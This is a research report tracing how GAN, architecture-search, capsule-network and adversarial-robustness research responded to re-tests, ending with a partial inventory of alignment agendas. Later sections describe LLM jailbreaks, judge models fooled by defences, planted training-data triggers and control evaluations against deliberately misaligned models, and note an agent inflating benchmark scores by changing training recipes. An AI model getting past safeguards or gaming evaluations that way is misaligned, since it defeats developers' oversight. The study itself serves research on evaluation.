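Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs' reputation for being difficult to train did lasting harm to GAN research. They note that the core network of StyleGAN, a popular family of GANs, still resembled a 2015 design, while diffusion models had adopted newer components. Outdated components might therefore explain much of the apparent gap between GANs and diffusion models.

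Huang and colleagues first replaced the classic loss with a "relativistic" one, which depends on the difference D(G(z)) − D(x) between the scores of a fake and a real image. Under the classic loss, the discriminator scores each image separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its fakes just past a single boundary between "fake" and "real", which leads to mode collapse. The team also added two penalties on the discriminator's slope, one at real images and one at fakes. On a test with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, this combination produced all 1,000, while the classic loss with the same penalties produced 693. With only the penalty at real images, training broke down under either loss.

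Next they rebuilt StyleGAN2. Removing its tricks worsened its FID on face photographs from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network then lowered it to 7.05. The loss therefore directly accounted for 0.8 points of the improvement and the network for 4.6, although Huang and colleagues say the network upgrade was only possible because the loss had made training stable. This fits what Lucic and colleagues found, since the new loss alone helped less than the other changes.

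With full training and tuning, the new model, R3GAN, scored 2.75 on the faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 in one pass, while a strong diffusion model scored 2.23 in 79 passes. Those are small images, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on large ones or on generating pictures from text. Their work is good evidence that researchers had not reached the limits of GANs when interest moved elsewhere, but it cannot show that GANs would match the best large image generators.

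Some other generators also use adversarial training. Dhariwal and Nichol mention earlier work in which a GAN-like setup improved the samples from diffusion models. DDGAN, one such hybrid in Huang and colleagues' comparisons, generates a CIFAR-10 image in four passes with an FID of 3.75. An early diffusion model scored slightly better, 3.21, but took 1,000 passes. Papers on such hybrids might be counted as diffusion research, and GAN counts would then understate how much adversarial training continues. Practical use can also outlast research interest. Sharma (2023), in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*, judged that GANs were still the most widely used generators in applied computer vision, for tasks such as sharpening images and filling in missing parts.

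### Did the re-test end the GAN wave?

GAN papers kept increasing after Lucic and colleagues posted their study in November 2017. The literature search in *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), later extended to June 2020, found more papers every year from 2014 to 2019. However, *Trends and fads in machine learning*, a company blog post about submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2020, already described GANs as declining. Both could be right. The first count covers applications in computer vision, which could have kept spreading while new methods, more typical of ICLR, became less common. GANs could also have declined only as a share of submissions.

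The later decline of GANs is clearer. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, mapped the abstracts of 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, placing similar papers close together. Colouring the map by year showed GAN research declining as diffusion models became more common. They labelled 380 papers as GAN research and 443 as diffusion research, even though diffusion had hardly appeared at the big conferences before 2021. Their labels cover only about half of the submissions, so the true numbers are higher.

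GAN research peaked much later in at least one area of application. *Rebalancing the Scales* (2025) reviewed papers that used GANs to create extra training examples for rare categories, such as unusual diseases. It found two papers in 2019, eight in 2020, 22 in 2021 and a peak of 42 in 2023, followed by 12 in 2024. Part of the drop in 2024 may be because databases had not yet indexed some papers. The number of papers was still growing in 2023, two years after diffusion models had beaten GANs on image quality.

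The early decline at ICLR came roughly two years after the re-test and well before Dhariwal and Nichol's result, so diffusion models cannot explain it. The re-test may have made reviewers less impressed by new loss functions, but researchers might equally have run out of promising variants, and the counts cannot separate these explanations. A yearly count of papers proposing new GAN losses would help, since the re-test should have discouraged those papers most.

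GAN research declined mainly because diffusion models replaced GANs as general-purpose image generators. Lucic and colleagues refuted only the claim that successive new loss functions had brought steady improvement. Diffusion research then absorbed some of the remaining GAN research.

### Searching for architectures

Neural architecture search followed a similar course. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search system into three parts. The search space is the set of network layouts the system may consider. The search strategy determines which ones to try, for example by evolution or reinforcement learning, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

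People design the search space, usually by limiting the search to a small building block, or cell, that the finished network repeats. One of Li and Talwalkar's cells for processing text has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from either the cell's starting input or an earlier node, and applies one of four operations. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so there are 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. That is far too many to try, but if nearly all of them work well, it hardly matters which one the search finds.

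The first systems trained every candidate network from scratch. NASNet-A took 2,000 GPU-days, or about five and a half years on one graphics processor, and AmoebaNet-B took 3,150. Weight sharing greatly reduced the computation needed. The system trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, and each candidate reuses the large network's weights instead of learning its own. With this method, the search stage of ENAS took half a GPU-day. Another system, DARTS, needed five GPU-days in total on CIFAR-10, including the selection of its final design. University groups had enough computing power for that, which probably helped the topic to grow.

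This saving makes evaluation less accurate, because borrowed weights give only a rough idea of how a candidate would perform after proper training. If the estimates rank candidates in the wrong order, even a sophisticated search strategy will pick mediocre ones.

### Giving random search the same budget

The obvious test of a search strategy is to compare it with choosing architectures at random. Earlier papers had done this, but with very few random architectures. The ENAS paper tried one, and the DARTS paper tried eight on text and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. They also added early stopping, which trains many candidates briefly and continues only with the best quarter at each round. This let them try more than 300 architectures on text and more than 700 on images. In a second version, they combined random search with weight sharing.

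The text benchmark is perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next word) on Penn Treebank, and the image benchmark is error rate on CIFAR-10. Lower scores are better on both.

| Method | Perplexity on text | Error on images |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
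| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

DARTS beat the weak random-search baseline by 3.7 points of perplexity on text and 0.53 percentage points of error on images. Adding early stopping alone to random search reduced those leads to 0.7 and 0.27, so about four-fifths of the lead on text and half of the lead on images had come from giving the baseline too few resources. With weight sharing, random search beat DARTS on text and trailed it by only 0.09 percentage points on images.

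However, random search did not clearly beat DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the text experiment with different random seeds, perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on images averaged an error of 2.92%. They had also adjusted the settings of the weight-sharing version over several rounds. DARTS seems to have kept a small advantage on images and probably had none on text.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods. None supplied all the code, random seeds and tuning details needed to reproduce its results exactly.

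### Comparing searched networks with average ones

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set an even lower bar. Random search tries many architectures and keeps the best, but Yang and colleagues simply drew eight at random from each method's own search space, trained them all and averaged their accuracy. They then ran each search method eight times and trained the architectures it found in exactly the same way. The relative improvement is

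RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

Both groups of networks share a search space and a training recipe, so any difference must come from the search strategy. A method that searches well should score above zero every time.

Yang and colleagues tested eight architecture search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the networks they found did worse than random ones. The median improvement was 0.24%, and results ranged from a 3.44% loss to a 2.87% gain. Only PDARTS beat the random networks on all five datasets.

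Further experiments traced the high published accuracies largely to training tricks. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10, first with a plain recipe and then with a full set of common tricks. The tricks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the best search method had beaten random sampling by 0.69 points. One random architecture trained with all the tricks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

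The search space also left little room for improvement. Among 214 architectures sampled from it at random, accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. With differences this small, luck in training can easily change the ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means that about 26% of pairs swapped order.

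Six of the eight methods were close relatives of DARTS, and Yang and colleagues excluded any method that needed four or more GPU-days to search, so their results do not show that NASNet-A's 2,000 GPU-days were wasted. They also do not show that searched networks are bad. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) state in *Neural Architecture Search* that automated designs have outperformed the best human ones on many tasks. This is compatible with the re-tests, because a search and a random draw will both return an excellent network if experts build a search space in which almost everything works.

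### Four years of growth, then decline

The number of papers kept rising after these results. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reported apparently exponential growth in papers per year, but warned that the re-tests had caused "serious scepticism of outsiders". *Trends and fads* counted five ICLR submissions on the topic in 2018 and 47 in 2020. White and colleagues reported more than 1,000 papers between 2020 and January 2023.

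One reason may be that researchers misunderstood the evidence. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) examines how later papers described an experiment by Xie and colleagues, which tested randomly wired networks as a baseline for judging search methods. Hundreds of papers on architecture search came out after it. More than 75% of the citing papers in the analysis presented the experiment as an example of architecture search working well, although it had shown how well networks could do without any search.

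At ICLR, the topic does seem to have shrunk after 2020. González-Márquez and Kobak found the keyword "neural architecture search" on 180 submissions from 2017 to 2024. Subtracting the five from 2018 and the 47 from 2020 leaves at most 128 for the four conferences from 2021 to 2024, or 32 a year. That is a fall from 1.8% of submissions in 2020 to less than 0.8%. The estimate is rough, since the two studies may have matched keywords differently. If it is about right, interest was falling at a leading conference while researchers were still publishing hundreds of papers a year on the topic elsewhere.

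By 2024, architecture search researchers were themselves discussing the field's lower profile. *DNA Family* (2024) suggests that people had lost confidence in the search process because it ranked candidates unreliably. It also mentions how much computation searching requires and how easily an existing architecture can be adapted to a new task. The paper proposes a fix for the ranking problem, which is a reason to emphasise that explanation. But the re-tests had also found unreliable ranking, so their results may have lowered interest slowly, more by deterring newcomers than by changing the minds of people already in the field.

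The re-tests therefore came before the decline in both waves, but publication kept growing for at least two years after them. Image generation and architecture search both had standard benchmarks and experiments that an outside team could repeat within months, yet negative results still took years to affect output. If claims in alignment research are harder to test, the link between evidence against an agenda and the number of people working on it is likely to be even weaker.

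For architecture search, the re-tests largely refuted the claim that clever search strategies produced the reported gains, at least among methods that used less compute. That weakened the topic, and reusing existing architectures then superseded it for many practical purposes. Neither architecture search nor generative adversarial networks looks orphaned, because both had many independent teams and did not depend on a single leader or funder.

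It is less certain that architecture search has ended in the strict sense. Language-model agents can now write and run training code, so they can propose and test new architectures themselves. Architecture search may therefore continue in papers labeled as work on agents or automated research. It would still have the same evaluation problem, because an agent that can change the training recipe along with the architecture could gain three percentage points on CIFAR-10 without finding a better design. Its networks would need the same comparison with random ones from the same search space, trained in the same way.

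## Case histories of capsule networks and adversarial robustness

Other researchers reported problems with capsule networks within two months of the paper that made them popular, sooner than happened with generative adversarial networks or architecture search. The most thorough test came more than five years later, when growth in capsule research had already stopped. Work on adversarial robustness, the effort to stop slight changes to an input from fooling a model, has continued through a long run of failed defences and still produces more than 200 papers a month. Researchers can drop capsules when they find a better method, but the problem of robustness remains until somebody solves it.

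### How capsules route by agreement

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a single number, such as how strongly a patch of an image resembles a nose. Convolutional networks, the standard image recognisers of the 2010s, slide the same feature detectors across the picture, so they can find an object wherever it appears. They recognise it less reliably when it is rotated or seen from a new angle. They may also classify a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth as a face. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the Picasso problem in *Learning with Capsules*.

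A capsule is a small group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers, or vector. The design that started the wave came from three researchers at Google Brain, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. In their version, the length of the vector represents the probability that an object or part is present. Its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each capsule shrinks its total input s with a "squashing" function:

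v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|)

Here |s| is the length of s. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 4 to 0.94, while the direction stays the same.

Routing by agreement determines how much of its output each capsule sends to each capsule in the layer above. Suppose a network has found a nose and a mouth, and the next layer has one capsule for faces and one for boats. Each part multiplies its own vector by learned matrices to predict the pose of each whole. The nose and the mouth both predict (2, 0) for the face, because they are where a face would have them. For the boat they predict (0, 2) and (0, −2), which conflict. The network then works as follows:

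1. Each part divides its output equally, half to the face and half to the boat.
2. Each higher capsule adds up what it receives and squashes the total. The face gets ½ × (2, 0) + ½ × (2, 0) = (2, 0), which shrinks to (0.8, 0). The boat's two inputs cancel to (0, 0).
3. Each part measures how well its predictions agree with these outputs by multiplying matching entries and adding them. Agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the face and 0 for the boat. The part adds these values to its running scores, which started at zero.
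4. The scores set new shares. The face's share is e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0), or 83%, and the boat's is 17%. The next round starts from these shares.

| Round | Share each part sends to the face | Length of the face vector | Length of the boat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.94 | 0 |

In principle this solves the Picasso problem. If the mouth sat above the nose, the two parts would predict different poses for the face, their predictions would partly cancel, and the face vector would stay short. With only one round of routing, all the shares are still equal, so the network does no real routing and is a useful control.

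### Good results on digits, ordinary ones on photographs

Sabour and colleagues tested their network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on pairs of overlaid digits. The capsule networks in the table were also trained to redraw the digit from the capsule's output.

| Error rate | Single digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsules, one round | 0.29% | 7.5% |
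| Capsules, three rounds | 0.25% | 5.2% |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the convolutional network made 39 mistakes and the full capsule network made 25. With only one round of routing, the capsule network made 29, so the extra rounds could explain only four of the 14 fewer mistakes. Without the redrawing task, the error rate was 0.34% with one round and 0.35% with three, so the extra rounds made no measurable difference. The benefit of routing was much clearer on overlapping digits. On digits rotated or stretched in ways that neither network had seen in training, the capsule network reached 79% accuracy and the convolutional network 66%.

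Sabour and colleagues reported an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with seven networks working together. They noted that convolutional networks had achieved about the same error when first applied to it. Within two years, the architecture-search papers were reporting errors below 3%. Sabour and colleagues blamed their error rate on the photographs' varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in the picture. They expected the method to need many more small insights before it could beat a mature technology.

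Others were less cautious. A month after the paper appeared, AIwire's *AI's Cool New Thing* (2017) described a "buzz" about capsules and reported that their backers hoped to greatly reduce the data and computing AI systems need.

### Slow on the available chips

Capsules did need less computing in one sense. *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes a capsule model that, according to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of the paper's convolutional network and a sixteenth of the parameters (the numbers a network learns). But it ran much more slowly in both of the main software frameworks and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

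Capsules were a poor match for the available tools. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but nearly all machine-learning research uses accelerators, chips that specialise in operations such as multiplying large matrices. Engineers tune a small set of those operations by hand, and anything outside the set runs badly. Barham and Isard tried tools that generate code for new operations automatically, but even for an ordinary convolution, these tools could search for an hour and still produce code eight times slower than it should have been. The best workaround was to build capsules from operations the frameworks already supported, but this moved about a hundred times more data than necessary.

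A group studying capsules could therefore run fewer experiments on the same budget than a group improving convolutional networks. Barham and Isard used the case to argue that systems engineers were speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Others have since developed this point into a general theory of how hardware affects which ideas succeed. But slow software cannot fully explain capsules' lack of success, because it would not account for the poor accuracy of the networks that researchers did train.

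### Dead capsules

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for a fault in the design. They trained networks with 121 architectures to check whether capsules assembled parts into wholes, as the theory required, and concluded that they did not.

One of their networks had five layers of capsules, with 16 in each layer except the last. Routing is meant to send a capsule's output to different places for different pictures. But in the second and third layers, each capsule in effect used fewer than two of its 16 possible destinations, so its route hardly depended on the picture. In the fourth layer, 63% of capsules were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to anything. The figure reached 84% in other experiments.

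Dead capsules stay dead because each training step adjusts a weight in proportion to the capsule's output, and the signal for changing that output is proportional to the weights. Once both are close to zero, neither can recover. The last layer avoids this because the training target acts on it directly, so the problem grows as researchers add intermediate layers. Mitterreiter and colleagues also found that giving every connection a fixed equal share produced better accuracy than routing by agreement, which weakens the case for capsule networks because routing was their main new component.

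Despite the paper's title, they mainly tested deeper networks on small images, and they concentrated on the original routing method. They expected similar designs to have the same weakness but could not test them all. There is less evidence from large images. The best capsule result they could find on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was 60.07% accuracy in 2019, compared with about 90% for leading convolutional networks and transformers two or three years later. The difference in dates does not fully explain the gap, because one widely used convolutional network had reached about 79% by 2016.

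### Which came first, the test or the slump?

The dates rule out the 2023 test as the cause of the slowdown:

- In October 2017, Sabour and colleagues posted their paper.
- In December 2017, Xi, Bing and Jin reported difficulties with more complex images, according to Mitterreiter and colleagues.
- In May 2018, *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) described routing as too costly for tasks the size of ImageNet.
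- In 2019, Barham and Isard published their account of the hardware problem. Paik, Kwak and Kim found in the same year that deeper capsule networks were no more accurate and that routing algorithms did not help.
- In June 2022, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reported that the yearly total of capsule papers had "somewhat stagnated".
- In January 2023, Mitterreiter and colleagues posted their test.

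So the test came after growth had ended, but while researchers were still interested. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that the number of capsule papers at top conferences was still rising in 2022. They wrote their survey to revive the topic, and suggested that newcomers had simply lacked a good introduction. That seems a weak explanation, because the topic had grown so quickly without one. The field was also expanding by about 30% a year, so a flat total of capsule papers meant that their share was falling rapidly.

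The early reports of trouble are more plausible causes of the decline, though they did not stop growth at once. Researchers may have treated them as engineering problems, which was reasonable in 2018. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst had just proposed a second routing method in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018), and many groups followed with their own. Mitterreiter and colleagues later gave a reason for a failure that researchers already knew about.

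### Transformers did something similar at lower cost

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, the same year as the capsule paper, and by 2021 researchers had adapted them to images. Their central operation, self-attention, is similar to routing. Both compare vectors by multiplying matching entries, then turn the results into shares that sum to one. In capsule networks each sender divides its output among the receivers, whereas in self-attention each receiver divides its attention among the senders, so every receiver gets some input. Mitterreiter and colleagues say this difference is why transformers avoid the dead-unit problem.

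Self-attention also needs much less computation. For a layer with n input vectors and n output vectors of d numbers each, Mitterreiter and colleagues say that the computation grows in proportion to n² × d² for routing and n² × d + n × d² for self-attention. With 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers, routing takes about 60 times as much computation, ignoring constant factors. Routing also needs a separate matrix for every pair of input and output capsules, a million in this example, while self-attention applies the same few matrices to every vector.

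Capsule researchers also moved in this direction. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019) used standard networks to find parts and wholes, and several later designs replaced routing with forms of attention. In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, a system that would build a hierarchy of parts without routing, but nobody had implemented it when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote.

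The original idea is still used where images are scarce, as in medicine. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a capsule network that marks lung lesions in scans. It was more accurate than the network it was compared with and used 95% fewer parameters. A later version routed only between neighbouring capsules and could handle 512 × 512 pixel images with about 1.5 million parameters, whereas the original design would have needed roughly two quadrillion. Some obstacles to scaling were therefore solvable. But the inventors of these systems ran the comparisons themselves, and the re-tests of GANs and architecture search showed that such comparisons can easily favour the new method. Theoretical work also continues. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the original routing procedure converges.

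Capsule networks declined mainly because other methods superseded them. Convolutional networks were already more accurate on photographs, and transformers then provided a less computationally demanding way to determine which vectors are relevant to each other. Re-tests refuted the narrower claim that routing by agreement builds a hierarchy of parts and improves accuracy, but mostly after enthusiasm had cooled. Hardware limitations made the topic harder to revive. Hinton's change of direction may have reduced attention to capsules, but many independent groups also worked on them, so the topic did not depend on him alone.

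### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Researchers had also hoped that capsule networks would resist adversarial examples. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe an experiment in which a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack that reduced a convolutional network to zero. The experimenters then attacked the capsules' voting mechanism, and accuracy fell to 4.83%. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, examined five components that distinguish the two designs and rejected the general belief that capsules are more robust. Many other defences have also seemed robust until researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

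An attacker creates a standard adversarial example by changing a picture's colour values, each by no more than a limit ε, usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now gives it the wrong label. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change for each one.

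Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Despite the shared word, it is a different technique from generative adversarial networks. It chooses the network's weights θ by solving

min over θ: E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong, E is the average over the training pictures, and |δ| is the largest change to any colour value. The inner part searches for the change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, and the cycle repeats. If each search takes ten steps, an update needs about eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the network may also have to be much larger, which adds further computation.

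Security is the obvious reason to study adversarial robustness, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also treats it as a separate measure of progress. Even a system that outperforms people on ordinary pictures can drop to random guessing when attacked, so it must make decisions very differently from a person.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

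Many papers at ICLR 2018 proposed defences against adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), posted in February before the conference met. Seven relied on an effect that made attacks harder to find without making the classifier much safer. Carlini later explained in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that slightly modified attacks were enough to expose the weakness.

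The following year Carlini and a larger group published guidance on how to test a defence properly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got round all 13 of the defences they examined from leading conferences, although the inventors had tried to test each one against attacks designed to defeat it. The two re-tests found serious faults in 20 of 22 defences. Both teams chose which defences to test, so this is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, but the papers had passed expert review.

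Some adversarial defences were broken within months, much faster than claims in the other waves were tested. About two years passed before anyone compared architecture search with random search on a fair budget, and five before the fullest examination of capsules. A single successful attack can refute a claim of security, but settling whether one image generator is better than another takes a large, balanced experiment.

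Fast refutation did not shrink the literature. A reading list that Carlini (2018) last updated in November 2019 linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. His full list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group there trained a program on his choices to continue the list, and by September 1, 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, 226 of them from August. These additions average roughly 240 a month, up from about 175 between 2019 and 2025. The program's choices may differ a little from Carlini's. Preprints as a whole have also multiplied, so the topic's share could have fallen, but researchers have clearly not abandoned it.

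### Robust accuracy on images since 2018

The public leaderboard RobustBench runs a common set of attacks on published defences. As of April 2026, its best result on CIFAR-10 was 73.7% accuracy under attack, from a 2024 model that scores 93.7% on unaltered pictures. Changes that a person would hardly notice still lower the best classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points. An undefended network scores 94.8% on unaltered pictures and zero under attack.

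Grouping the leaderboard's 98 defences by year of publication shows when the work happened:

| Year | Defences listed | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 18 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 25 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 17 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 4 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.7% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | 73.7% |

The only entry from 2018 is the best-known version of adversarial training, which appeared at the same conference as the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested. It has held up in that it still reaches 44% robust accuracy under much stronger attacks, and the current leader is based on it. But further gains have become harder to achieve. The best robust accuracy rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by only 8 in the next four years, and the leading model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. On RobustBench's harder version,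 with 100 kinds of object, the best robust accuracy is 42.7%.

The five defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table all score below 8%, and one scores exactly zero. All five date from 2019 or 2020, after the first re-test, and two appeared at ICLR 2020. Researchers evidently repeated the mistake, and reviewers accepted papers that made it, despite a highly visible negative result.

The empty last row is the closest thing here to a sign of decline. Listing is voluntary, and several entries are different sizes of one method, so the count for any single year is weak evidence. Still, the fall from 25 defences in 2020 to none in the 16 months from January 2025 suggests that people had stopped competing on this benchmark, although they had not solved it. The number of papers on adversarial examples was growing, so many had turned to other work on the subject.

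### From image classifiers to language models

Much of that interest moved to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shift has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had led re-tests of image defences, so they know the earlier failures well and may be quicker than most to expect new ones.

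Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block. The contrast with images looks like this:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | Causes a wrong label | Produces "harmful" text, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may change | Each colour value, by a small amount | Any text, and in some studies the model's own weights |
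| Source of the strongest attacks | Automated search | Often human experts |
| What a defence must preserve | Accuracy on a fixed test | Usefulness on an open-ended range of tasks |
| Repeating someone else's test | Usually possible | Often impossible, because companies change their models without notice |

These difficulties make each other worse. Since nobody can define harm formally, researchers usually ask a second language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. If a defence filters answers much as the judge grades them, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Strong automated attacks, the standard remedy for such errors, are much weaker on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

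Machine unlearning has changed in a similar way. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example from a trained model, for which exact solutions exist. With language models, it usually means removing the model's knowledge of a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping its knowledge of ordinary biology. No one can list all the documents that contributed to such knowledge, and a model that no longer answers questions about the subject may still contain it.

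One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one, so the added difficulty is a sign of maturity. This has some force, because a limit of 8 colour steps never described what an actual attacker would do. But the limit gave researchers a common measure, and without it they could not have used RobustBench to show that some defences score near zero. Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of work and have each paper state whether it aims at practical security or scientific understanding.

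Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may well be true of typical attacks, but reply that the worst case has barely improved. Their subtitle, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, claims more than that reply supports. If defences are as hard to evaluate as they maintain, researchers cannot easily show a lack of progress either. The better-supported conclusion is that a language-model defence can now last longer without anyone knowing whether it works.

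### A wave that belongs to both fields

Robustness was a safety topic before researchers turned to language models, since a system that fails under slight pressure is hard to trust with anything important. The link to safety is closer now because jailbreaks, hidden triggers planted in training data and the removal of dangerous knowledge all concern whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of the researchers working on these problems previously studied robustness in image models.

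Differing definitions of safety complicate any comparison between machine learning and alignment. Silva's definition, which covers the misuse of highly capable systems, would probably include a paper on jailbreaks but not one on altered photographs of cats. A researcher who moved from altered photographs to jailbreaks would then count as leaving machine learning and entering alignment, although the research question had hardly changed. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, which includes robustness, the same researcher would have been working on safety all along.

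The reasons for change also depend on what one counts. Re-tests refuted many individual defences. Nothing has superseded adversarial training on images, and developers now use a version of it to train language models to resist known attacks. Researchers left the competition over small image changes while the problem was still open, and much of the effort moved to language models. Robustness therefore cannot serve as an independent machine-learning case for judging alignment. A fair tally would count it on both sides or on neither.

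## Inventories: which alignment agendas survive from year to year

The Shallow Review's yearly lists of alignment agendas can be used to test roughly which agendas survive, which the counts of machine-learning papers could not do. Its three editions are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Comparing the 2023 and 2025 editions shows which agendas lasted two years, but the result depends heavily on what counts as the same agenda.

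### How the lists are made

An agenda qualified for the 2023 list if the reviewers knew of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The reviewers left out policy work and made no effort to find research by academics who did not describe it as alignment. They expected the list to contain more than ten mistakes. For the 2024 list, they spent about an hour on each entry. They also searched conferences and preprints for work that had not appeared on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers post.

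The 2025 search was much wider. As *Methodology* explains, it covered the year to November 30, 2025 and included every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. The reviewers added a year of forum posts and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. Software gathered more than 3,000 links, a language model sorted them, and people then checked and reclassified the results. Ten friends reviewed a draft, and the reviewers asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

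Mistakes still got through. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that three of its works were listed under invented titles, although the links led to real papers, and that one listed critique of its approach did not exist. Arb Research has since corrected the titles. The comparison below relies more on agenda headings and descriptions than on individual papers, so such errors should affect it less.

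The lists contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research gives two reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown." Technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, but the number of papers grew faster. At the 82% annual growth in papers calculated earlier, 200 links would have become about 660 in two years, so growth in papers could explain most of the increase. The wider search probably mattered too, because the number of links rose by half in the first year and by 167% in the second, when the systematic search began.

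A wider search makes survival look higher, because reviewers are more likely to find small agendas that are still active. It also makes more agendas look new, because some of them already existed but were missed by earlier reviews.

### Tracing 47 agendas from 2023 to 2025

The lists do not track agendas from year to year, so the matches and counts below are this report's own. They cover every agenda with its own description in the four main sections of the 2023 list. They exclude the fifth section, which describes organisations that pursue many agendas at once. Activation engineering has two entries in the 2023 list, which count here as one.

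Copies of the 2023 list also differ slightly. One includes an entry on editing single facts stored in a model, while another includes a one-person interpretability project. The comparison uses only the 47 agendas that appear in both copies, and sorts them as follows:

- *Same name* means that the 2025 list has a heading with the 2023 name, ignoring team names and small changes of wording.
- *Renamed or merged* means that a 2025 heading has the same aim and some further connection to the old entry, such as a shared researcher, closely matching wording or a reference to the old name.
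- *None* means that no 2025 heading passes either test.

| Agenda in 2023 | What it tries to do | Heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do, including dangerous things | Same name |
| Red-teams | Attack models to expose bad behaviour | Same name |
| Concept-based interpretability | Find high-level ideas, such as deception, inside a model | Same name |
| Causal abstractions | Check whether a network follows a simpler algorithm | Same name |
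| Activation engineering | Change a model's internal signals to steer it | Same name |
| Developmental interpretability | Study how structure forms during training | Same name |
| Control evaluations | Test safeguards against a deliberately misaligned model | Same name |
| Mild optimisation | Make AI settle for "good enough" | Same name |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Track how models drift as they learn from other models | Same name |
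| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | Same name |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful agents would seek power | Same name |
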